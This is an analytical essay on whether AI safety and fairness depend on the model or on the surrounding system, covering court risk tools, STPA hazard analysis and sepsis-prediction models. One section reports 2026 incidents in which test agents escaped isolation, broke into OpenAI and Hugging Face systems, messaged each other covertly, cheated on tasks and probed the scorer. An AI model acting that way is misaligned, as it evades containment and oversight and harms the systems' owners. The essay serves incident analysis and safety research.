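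One hospital had hired technologists who already knew CT scanning. Its radiologists often knew less than the technologists they supervised, found this embarrassing and began to stay out of the control room, so the technologists took over much of the daily running. At the other hospital the technologists were new to the machine, and the radiologists gave orders and took over the controls. Both departments became less centralised over time, but the first did so much more. Testing the scanner could not have predicted this difference, because both hospitals had the same one, but someone who knew which staff had CT experience might have had a fair chance of predicting it.

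*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) found a similar split within a single American hospital. Radiologists in three departments used AI tools that often disagreed with them without giving reasons. The lung cancer specialists regularly investigated the disagreements and used the AI results in their final judgements, but radiologists in the breast cancer and bone age departments did not do so consistently. The departments used different tools, so the comparison is less controlled than Barley's. Still, a tool's accuracy score is weak evidence of a department's accuracy when its radiologists may be disregarding the tool.

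### Cases chosen because they fit

Winner chose the bridges, the moulding machines and the harvester because they fitted his argument. One true counterexample, however it was found, is enough to refute the claim that machines are always neutral tools. It was therefore worth measuring the bridges to check whether his account was true. Chosen cases are much weaker support for the claim that designs *commonly* settle political questions, because designs without political effects rarely become famous examples. Joerges thought that almost any building would show its designer failing to control people, but he admitted that it was hard to name examples without starting a long debate.

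Pinch and Bijker's interpretive flexibility can be found in any device, because any device has users who see it differently. A developer cannot use the concept to predict which group will prevail. Barley's design is better in this respect because he watched both departments before they had settled into a pattern, and he could have found that they changed in the same way. But he had only two hospitals, and he explained the difference after he had seen it.

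These studies support the conceptual claim, since who controlled a scan depended on the combination of department and machine. They offer little support for the predictive claim, because none of them compares test results with later harm across multiple devices. Testers can use them to find things to test, such as the effect of a default threshold or of a user forgetting to mention a symptom. To test the theories themselves, an analyst would have to take a set of AI systems chosen by someone else and write down, before anyone uses them, which people each system will harm and how.

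## Conceptual arguments against studying a model alone

The history of a machine can show that its setting mattered in that case. To show that testing a model alone is the wrong kind of test, critics need an argument either about what words such as "fair" and "safe" apply to or about what a model could detect. Selbst, boyd and their colleagues made the first kind of argument about fairness, and Narayanan and Kapoor made the second about misuse.

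### Three frames for one court tool

Computer science students learn abstraction, which means treating a program as a black box described only by its inputs and outputs. Software would be unmanageable without it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers on fair machine learning had abstracted away the thing they wanted to study. In their view, fairness is a property of a social system such as a court or an employer, and calling the software fair is a category error because it is only one part of that system.

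Their main example is a tool that American courts use before trial to score the risk that a defendant will fail to appear at a hearing. A judge then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention. An analyst can draw the boundary around this system in three places.

In the *algorithmic frame*, a researcher studies the model and measures how well it reproduces the labels in its training data and in new data. Nobody can define fairness inside this frame. In the *data frame*, the researcher also examines the inputs and outputs, and can ask whether past records are biased or compare error rates by race. Much of the research on fair machine learning uses this frame. The *sociotechnical frame* adds the judge and the court, and its output is a decision about somebody's liberty instead of a score.

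The *framing trap* is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. For example, suppose a tool recommends release for 60 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, A and B. Judges follow that recommendation for 90% of the people in group A who receive it and 70% of those in group B, and they release no one else. The court then releases 54 people from group A and 42 from group B, a gap of 12 percentage points, even though the tool recommended release at the same rate for both groups.

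A test of the tool alone can also show a gap between groups when the court releases them equally. If the tool recommended release for 77 people in group B and the judges behaved as before, the court would release 54 people from each group, although the test would show a gap of 17 points. Equal recommendations are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for equal treatment. The test result is still useful, because anyone who also knows the judges' habits can use it to calculate what the court will do.

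To avoid the trap, Selbst and colleagues recommend what the sociologist John Law called "heterogeneous engineering", which means planning for the people and the machinery together. A mobile phone, for example, needs networks, contracts between carriers, and regulators to work. They suggest a black box that contains at least one technical and one social element, rather than all of society, and a clear statement of what is inside it, so that others know how far a guarantee of fairness extends.

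### The other four traps

The *portability trap* is the harm or error that follows when a tool built for one social setting is moved to another. Programmers learn to value reusable code, and machine learning makes reuse easy because predicting reoffending, loan default and poor performance at work are all the same kind of classification task. But even two court districts may differ in what people consider unfair. Statistical methods for adapting a model to new data treat the new setting as a change in the distribution of the data, which Selbst and colleagues consider too limited a description of a court. Borrowing Akrich's idea of scripts, they propose that developers write down the use they have in mind, and that courts assume an off-the-shelf "fair" algorithm may need changing or may not work there at all. They acknowledge that a tool fitted closely to one court is of little use to the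 next.

The *formalism trap* is the failure to account for the full meaning of an idea such as fairness. Mathematics cannot choose between conflicting definitions of fairness, because which error to equalise across groups depends on the setting. If an employer's screening program wrongly rejects a candidate, that person loses the chance of the job, while wrongly accepting one means an extra interview for the employer. In a court, the most important error may be keeping a harmless person locked up.

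The legality of a decision also depends on how it was made. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. American regulators have a hiring guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. If the guideline applied to courts, the invented court would fail, since 42 is 78% of 54. But failing only opens an inquiry. The employer may answer that the hiring test is necessary for the job, and the complainant may then show that the employer refused an equally good test that discriminates less. A designer who builds in the 80% figure automates the first step of this process but omits the argument that follows. Selbst and colleagues would preserve that argument by giving defence lawyers a formal way to contest a score before the judge. They also want researchers to ask whose problem a given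 definition solves, and to put off what Pinch and Bijker called closure until more groups have been heard.

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, found the framing trap in the common research problem of how much accuracy a developer must give up to make a model fairer. Researchers usually measure accuracy as agreement with past labels. If lenders once marked reliable Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that repeats the mistake counts as accurate. Correcting it would make the model fairer and more often right about people, but would lower its score against the old labels. The fault lies in the labels, so this example supports the data frame at least as much as the sociotechnical one. However, a researcher has to know something about the history of lending to know that the labels are wrong.

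The *ripple effect trap* is the failure to see how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the institution that adopts it. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference by a private company, and her habits may change as she sees more scores. At sentencing, the law recognises at least seven reasons for punishment, including deterrence and rehabilitation. A tool that predicts reoffending puts a number on only one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and judges may come to give that one more weight. Defendants may also change their behaviour, for example by lying on the questionnaire used by COMPAS, the program that ProPublica examined, which asked how many of their friends had been arrested. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies, which could show whether judges follow the scores before a tool is fully adopted. They also want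 designers to plan for changes of purpose, such as a newly elected government using a tool designed to reduce the jail population to increase it instead.

The *solutionism trap* is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. A state that wants fewer people in jail before trial could presume release for everyone charged with a nonviolent crime, and would then not need to score their risk. A designer who starts with a model and works outwards never considers this option. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest going through the traps in reverse, beginning with whether to build anything. They accept that designers sometimes cannot make this decision, as in Pennsylvania, where a statute mandated a risk tool for sentencing.

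Remedies inside the software can also conflict with remedies outside it. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and concluded that fairness depends on the whole decision process, including its organisational parts. They point out that a rule against recording people's gender or ethnicity conflicts with the usual technical methods, which need that information to check whether one group does worse. Their review describes what researchers assume and, like the five traps, does not show how often a tool that passes a fairness test goes on to produce unfair decisions.

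### From fairness to safety

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the five traps to fair machine learning, AI safety, and work on robots and vehicles that operate around people. They identify the central fears of these fields as inequality, extinction and accident, respectively, and see all three fields as attempts to escape the framing trap. AI safety researchers, for example, ask what could happen when a powerful system pursues an objective its designers specified badly.

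Andrus and colleagues apply the traps to safety loosely in places. They illustrate a frame that is still too narrow with the difference between lending and pretrial detention, which is a fairness example. For ripple effects they use self-driving cars, saying that engineers model the cars' influence on traffic but seldom ask whether such cars should dominate future transport. For solutionism they use the European Union's data protection law, whose vague requirements let powerful companies set their own standards. None of these examples shows a trap undermining an AI safety technique, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

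The framing trap applies if a human overseer takes the judge's place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that monitoring software flags 95 of every 100 dangerous actions an AI agent attempts, and the staff who review the flags stop 60% of those. They stop 57, and the other 43 go ahead. A developer who reported only the 95% would make the same mistake as the designer of the court tool. The portability trap also applies, perhaps more strongly than in fairness, because companies sell a general-purpose model for use in settings they have never seen.

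The formalism trap applies less well to the worst harms. People disagree about what is fair, and that disagreement is part of the concept. Almost everyone agrees that a man-made epidemic would be a harm, so a developer can train a model not to help cause one without taking sides on what counts as harm, though there is plenty of room to disagree about how much ordinary biology the model should refuse to discuss. Fairness also involves comparing groups over many decisions, whereas a single act may do great damage. Pilot studies, the most practical remedy for ripple effects, cannot show whether a system would cause extinction.

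Andrus and colleagues propose that graduate students in AI train in something like a legal or medical clinic, where they would work for a long time with people affected by a problem. This might help students notice what a formula leaves out. The paper leaves the details to later work.

### The information a model lacks

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in 2024 in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Their argument depends on who controls the information the model sees. In the phishing case, the attacker does not show the model the malicious page or attachment, so his request looks the same as one from a marketing department. Better training would not help the model tell the two apart, because the difference is not in the text.

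This differs from a jailbreak, which tricks a model into breaking its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but the phisher breaks no rule. They also argue that someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, and that the hardest steps are obtaining materials, growing the cultures and spreading them. A propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. They cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones.

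The biology example is the weakest of these because it depends partly on the claim that the relevant information is already easy to find online. A more capable model could make that claim out of date by helping with the laboratory work. The phishing example avoids this problem because a more capable model would still receive the same ambiguous request.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their claim applies less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks on the model itself, and that training models to refuse has some use. Besides sexual images of children, they make an exception for the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They corrected the essay, but added that refusing to produce any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off for many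 developers, while refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

This correction is important, though it appears only in a footnote, because it means that a model without the context can still prevent misuse wherever a blanket refusal would block little legitimate use. How much it would block depends on the kind of request. Refusing to give detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus would inconvenience far fewer people than refusing to write emails. Seen this way, the argument is about the tradeoff between preventing misuse and blocking legitimate use, and the essay's title is too general.

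Their four recommendations are as follows:

- Put the main defences against misuse where attackers use the output, as email scanners do.
- Judge the release of a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.
- Use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a model, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Whether someone can misuse the model is not worth testing, since the answer is always yes.
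- Let outsiders with suitable incentives lead the red teaming. A developer who built a powerful hacking system and saw it work would have to admit to releasing a model that helps hackers.

Developers control some defences outside the model. A company that runs its own model can review an account that has made hundreds of requests, which gives it far more evidence of intent than a single request does. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than building safety into the model, although they noted that developers had published little about how well it works. They also admit that defences outside developers' control place a large burden on the rest of society. For example, everyone now has to learn that a realistic picture may be fake.

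### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to giving the model more context as an answer to the phishing argument, because a model would need extensive access to a user's personal information to judge that user's intentions. This would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each component gets only the access it needs, and would create a new store of data for attackers to steal. They also credited model training with reducing harmful or biased outputs and slowing down casual attackers.

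Their next major essay on the subject, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), compared restrictions on releasing models with resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They had long argued that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take time to adopt it, but they acknowledged that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to do so. They wrote that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. They therefore favour measures such as screening orders for synthetic biology materials and testing the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids.

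They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, and that the American federal government is bad at this. This weakens the practical claim, because a defence outside the model may be the best one in theory and still be worse than a restriction on the model if nobody builds it.

Narayanan and Kapoor still test AI systems. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes the 2024 essay among those that set out their overall framework. It also includes their work on measuring the reliability of AI agents and on evaluating them with long, messy tasks.

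### Where to draw the boundary

All engineers leave things out. A bridge designer, for example, reasonably uses a figure for the heaviest likely load instead of studying each lorry driver. The objection to a narrow frame holds only when the missing element varies and affects the result, as the judges' behaviour did in the hypothetical court. Selbst and colleagues themselves say that including the whole network of people and things would destroy the benefits of abstraction.

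Their advice to include at least one social element gives a designer no rule for when to stop adding them. Suppose the judges in the invented court follow every recommendation, so that the tool and the judges together show no gap between the groups. They release all 60 people in group A without conditions, but they set bail for 30 of the 60 in group B, and 10 of those cannot pay, so 60 people go home from group A and 50 from group B. A frame that included the judges' decisions to follow the tool but left out bail would miss this difference, just as the narrower frame missed the judges. After adding bail, the analyst could go on to ask who had been arrested in the first place.

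A workable rule might be to extend the frame until the next element is unlikely to change the decision at hand. Applying this rule requires some evidence about that element, which designers often lack. They can still at least state what the frame contains. A court that reads "equal recommendations, judges' decisions not included" is less likely to mistake the result for a promise about how its judges will decide.

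In practice, people often draw the boundary around what they can control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a report on reducing risks from advanced models that covers measures in the model and the surrounding system but leaves out broader controls. That scope is reasonable for a report about what the forum's members do, but the report cannot show that measures elsewhere would work less well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the dispute without trying to settle it. It calls many of the criticisms of model-centred governance compelling, but also reports the opposing view that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that the developer can prevent these most efficiently.

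In a comment on the 2024 essay, posted on the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, a reader who teaches law objected that the properties of a technology matter. Terrorists have used aeroplanes as weapons and drugs contributed to the opioid crisis, the reader pointed out, yet societies still regulate both so that they are safe in ordinary and even slightly careless use. A defender of the essay could reply that "ordinary use" is itself a context, with pilots, prescriptions and dosage instructions. That is true, but once regulators have fixed those conditions, people can treat safety as a property of the product, and "safe" on a drug is shorthand for "safe when taken as directed". General-purpose models are harder to label in this way because they have no single set of directions. The shorthand might work well enough for narrower products, such as a chatbot that only answers questions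 about train times.

### Harm without a malicious user

The phishing argument assumes that a person has a harmful purpose that the model cannot detect. In July 2026, the models themselves took the harmful actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had set. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls this a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways its makers did not intend.

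The argument about missing information does not explain this case, because no attacker was hiding a purpose from the models. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, partly because an organisation would make a system prove itself in less critical work before trusting it with consequential decisions. That reasoning does not cover this case either, because the break-in at OpenAI happened during testing, when an organisation is still finding out whether a system deserves that trust.

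The incident is still consistent with the sociotechnical claim, because the harm depended on the laboratory as well as the models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and the models exploited vulnerabilities in its shared infrastructure. With better isolation, the same models might have done no damage outside the test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community has largely seen such incidents as a crisis of alignment, and they offer a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. A stronger barrier is a sensible defence against both phishing and agents that break out of a test. Training might also make an agent less inclined to break out, but it cannot teach a model to distinguish a phisher's request from a marketer's.

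## Accident investigations and system safety

Engineers were investigating software accidents long before AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI. Nancy Leveson of MIT built much of system safety on such investigations. Her work starts from a distinction between reliability and safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause deaths, injuries or other losses that its owners and the public want to avoid. Leveson thinks engineers too often take reliability as proof of safety.

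### The same fault in two machines

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably without any part failing. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the legs jolted as they unfolded, causing their sensors to send a brief signal that the software treated as a landing, so it cut the engines about 40 metres up. The software followed its specification, which did not mention such false signals, although other engineers knew that sensors of that type often gave them.

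*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, describes a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. An older machine, the Therac-20, contained one of the same programming errors, but its hardware stopped the beam from firing in a dangerous setting, so the error only blew fuses. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, and the error killed patients. Someone who examined only the code could have found the error in both machines without knowing which one was dangerous. Correcting the code would still have prevented the deaths it caused.

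In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful their staff are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. His theory is hard to refute, because a system that has had no serious accident could still have one later.

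The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation comes to accept a danger it can see. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) reconstructs the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time, engineers examined the damage, judged it acceptable and compared the next case with the last, so they gradually accepted more damage. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Most of the people involved were following procedure, not secretly breaking rules. Some engineers objected to launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them.

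### Hazard analysis for a benefits chatbot

Leveson's method for finding dangers before they cause an accident is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which she and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). They treat safety as a problem of control. People and machines have to keep the system out of hazardous states, and accidents follow when that control is missing, wrong or late. The method could be used, for example, on a chatbot that a city council plans to build to advise tenants on housing benefit.

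The analysts begin with the *losses* they want to prevent. A tenant might lose her home because she never claimed money she was entitled to, or fall into debt because the council overpaid her and wants the money back. The analysts then name the *hazards* that could lead to these losses. One is that a tenant acts on wrong advice and nobody can correct it before the deadline. Wrong advice alone is not a hazard, since a caseworker might correct it the next day.

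Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set targets for the chatbot team, the team loads the benefit rules, the chatbot advises the tenant or passes her to a caseworker, and the caseworker decides claims. Complaints, appeals and transcripts carry information back up. The diagram already shows a gap, because a tenant whom the chatbot wrongly tells not to apply never makes a claim, which leaves the council with no refusal or appeal to learn from.

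For each instruction in the diagram, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*. Leveson and Thomas list four ways an action can be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action when it is needed | The chatbot does not pass a tenant with an eviction notice to a caseworker |
| Taking the action creates the hazard | The chatbot tells an eligible tenant not to apply |
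| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team loads new benefit rules a week after they take effect |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | Staff stop reading transcripts after the first month |

*Scenarios* explain how each unsafe action could come about. The chatbot might tell an eligible tenant not to apply because the model misread a rule, or because the team had loaded last year's rules. The tenant may have mentioned a job without saying how few hours she works, and the chatbot may not have asked. Or the team may have set up the chatbot to settle questions by itself because managers wanted fewer phone calls. The analysts also look for ways good advice could still fail, such as a referral to a closed phone line.

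STPA turns these results into *constraints*. The chatbot must never tell anyone not to apply, and must ask about working hours before it discusses eligibility. The team must load new rules before they take effect. Managers must not count referrals to caseworkers against the team, and staff must call back a sample of tenants who asked about eligibility and never claimed. A tester can check the chatbot's constraints with fixed prompts, so offline evaluation has a use within STPA. The constraints on staff and managers need a different check, because no model score measures whether people follow them.

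Researchers have applied STPA to AI systems several times. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues used STPA and an older technique on text-to-image models, and found social and ethical hazards in the interactions among models, users and development teams. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed systems based on linear regression, reinforcement learning and a generative model, and concluded that STPA's steps carried over with a few adaptations. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published argument for keeping an untrustworthy AI agent under control, and reported causes of hazards that a less structured analysis might miss. These studies are good evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI, but the researchers judged their own results, and none of them checked whether deployments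 analysed with STPA had fewer accidents.

### Lessons from past disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs argue that AI developers have failed to learn six lessons from other industries: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators. Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the suppression of bad news. Its risk department ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds triggered the run that destroyed the bank.

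Certification can also shift blame to operators. When Air France flight 447 crashed, the autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so officially only the pilots could have failed. Kroll and colleagues take this example from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who calls people in that position a "moral crumple zone".

Their account of Chernobyl is less well supported. They say investigators found no broken component and no operator who departed from procedure. But Soviet officials blamed the operators in 1986, and when the International Atomic Energy Agency shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design in 1992, it did not entirely clear them.

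The remedies they recommend are mostly organisational, and they warn against adopting any of them mechanically. For example, they cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the dissent as a formality. Their best precedent comes from the technology industry, where large internet companies agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and engineers can hold back new features once a service has used up that allowance. Managers can still override the engineers, but the companies deliberately make this difficult.

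Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially where such questions distract from how components interact in real systems. Their evidence does not support going this far. Past disasters show that organisations matter a great deal, but they cannot show that a new component will never behave in ways that deserve study in their own right.

Dobbe came to a related conclusion in his response to the first International AI Safety Report. He uses Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility" to describe how software has no physical limits, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what it should or should not do. He considers large generative models the extreme case. He also argues that engineers should work out safety requirements from the context of use before applying them to the model. A general-purpose model has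 no fixed context, so he calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests simpler models for many safety-critical jobs.

His own example of weather forecasting weakens this. If trained pilots and fresh measurements can make an unreliable forecast safe to use, an inscrutable model may also be safe to use where someone can catch its errors in time. His objection to the term "unintended harm" is stronger. He argues that once developers know a kind of malfunction occurs, they can foresee it and should not leave users to prevent it.

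### The agent incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder test for system safety than a faulty sensor, because the agents took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, and found faults at several levels.

Some of the causes were in the test set-up. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Agents that were supposed to work separately shared a login for the service that supplied software packages, and began leaving each other messages there. The test, called ExploitGym, also contained tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. It later found that running the test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack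 infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This comparison is good evidence for the practical claim because it changed what surrounded the model.

Monitoring and response failed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the company's missed signals as the main news in the technical report. In late May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service. It fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not understand what the message board meant. Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on 16 July, three days before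 OpenAI discovered it through its own alert.

OpenAI also blamed the models' behaviour. The models cheated on tasks, kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had rewarded it.

The main outside source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with the safety organisation Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, often after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The investigation also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR found that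 they had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and that the attack came mainly from attempts to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do.

METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, noted in a summary that the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their remit. The independent evidence therefore covers the agents, but OpenAI itself supplied the evidence about its conduct as an organisation. An air accident investigator would not accept an inquiry that examined the autopilot but relied on the airline's own account of its maintenance.

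Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems during tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a model failure. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its operational security, which had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and two faults in the models.

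In September Anthropic withdrew much of its initial interpretation. It had accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. It now concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. Its researchers had rerun the incidents from intermediate points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents, but it wanted Claude to behave well when isolation fails.

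Anthropic had been slow to notice as well. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the company's response gave no indication its own systems would ever have caught them. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Investigators usually begin with a failure and look for what came before it. By July 2026 METR had documented 44 cases of agents that defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many runs the cases came from. Anthropic's July review was unusual in also counting uneventful runs. It covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude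 entered real systems. Even these figures don't give the probability that a model will attack when a test is accidentally open to the internet. Anthropic reviewed the runs in which it believed Claude could have gone online, but Claude may have had no internet access in many of them, and the review missed other runs in which it did.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The alert of 27 June now looks like an obvious reason to stop the run, and the decision to continue resembles the acceptance of damaged seals before Challenger. To judge that decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had seen and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it improved that monitoring using knowledge of this incident. STPA avoids some hindsight bias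 because analysts apply it before anything goes wrong, though they can only cover the scenarios they think of. Anthropic admitted that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Unlike investigators of a reactor explosion, investigators of an AI accident can rerun the model from the middle of the accident and change one thing at a time. OpenAI's comparison with ChatGPT's normal software shows that they can vary the surrounding software in the same way. They cannot do this with the actions of the staff on call, so evidence about the model is likely to be more precise than evidence about the organisation, regardless of which contributed more to the harm.

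## Deployed models that passed their tests and failed in use

A hospital alarm that sounds too often, or a score that sends help to the wrong patients, can be in use for years before anyone compares its results with what its developer promised. Researchers have made that comparison for several systems, mostly in medicine and public administration. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on the predictive claim, that tests of a model alone are poor predictors of harm in use.

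### Epic's first sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records to a large share of American hospitals, released a model that calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, which would mean that the model usually gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it.

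In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the stored records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. The model caught just 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, though an alarm helps most when doctors have overlooked a case.

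In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why Epic's model performed worse than the company had reported. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who already suspected sepsis could therefore raise the score by treating it, and Epic's test could count that as a successful prediction. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's definition of sepsis was of little use to a hospital, but he did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis. Epic objected in a press statement that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model.

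The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first Covid case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker. The study did not check how many alerts were correct. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

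Other hospitals still adopted the model after the Michigan findings. Harris Health, a public system in Houston, began using it in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments during 2023. The model gave an alert in the six hours before onset for only 14.7% of sepsis cases. Among septic patients who triggered an alert, half had already developed sepsis when it came, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

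### One model that scores 0.86 and 0.62

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it prospectively on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time the model performed about as well as Epic had reported, or better.

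False alarms remained common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, about twice the proportion for version 1. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a setting that works well at one hospital may work poorly at another.

Epic recommends disregarding scores from the first hour when a patient has no blood count, so the researchers' AUC also excludes anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of septic patients at Michigan. The number of patients the model can help therefore depends partly on how fast a hospital's laboratory works.

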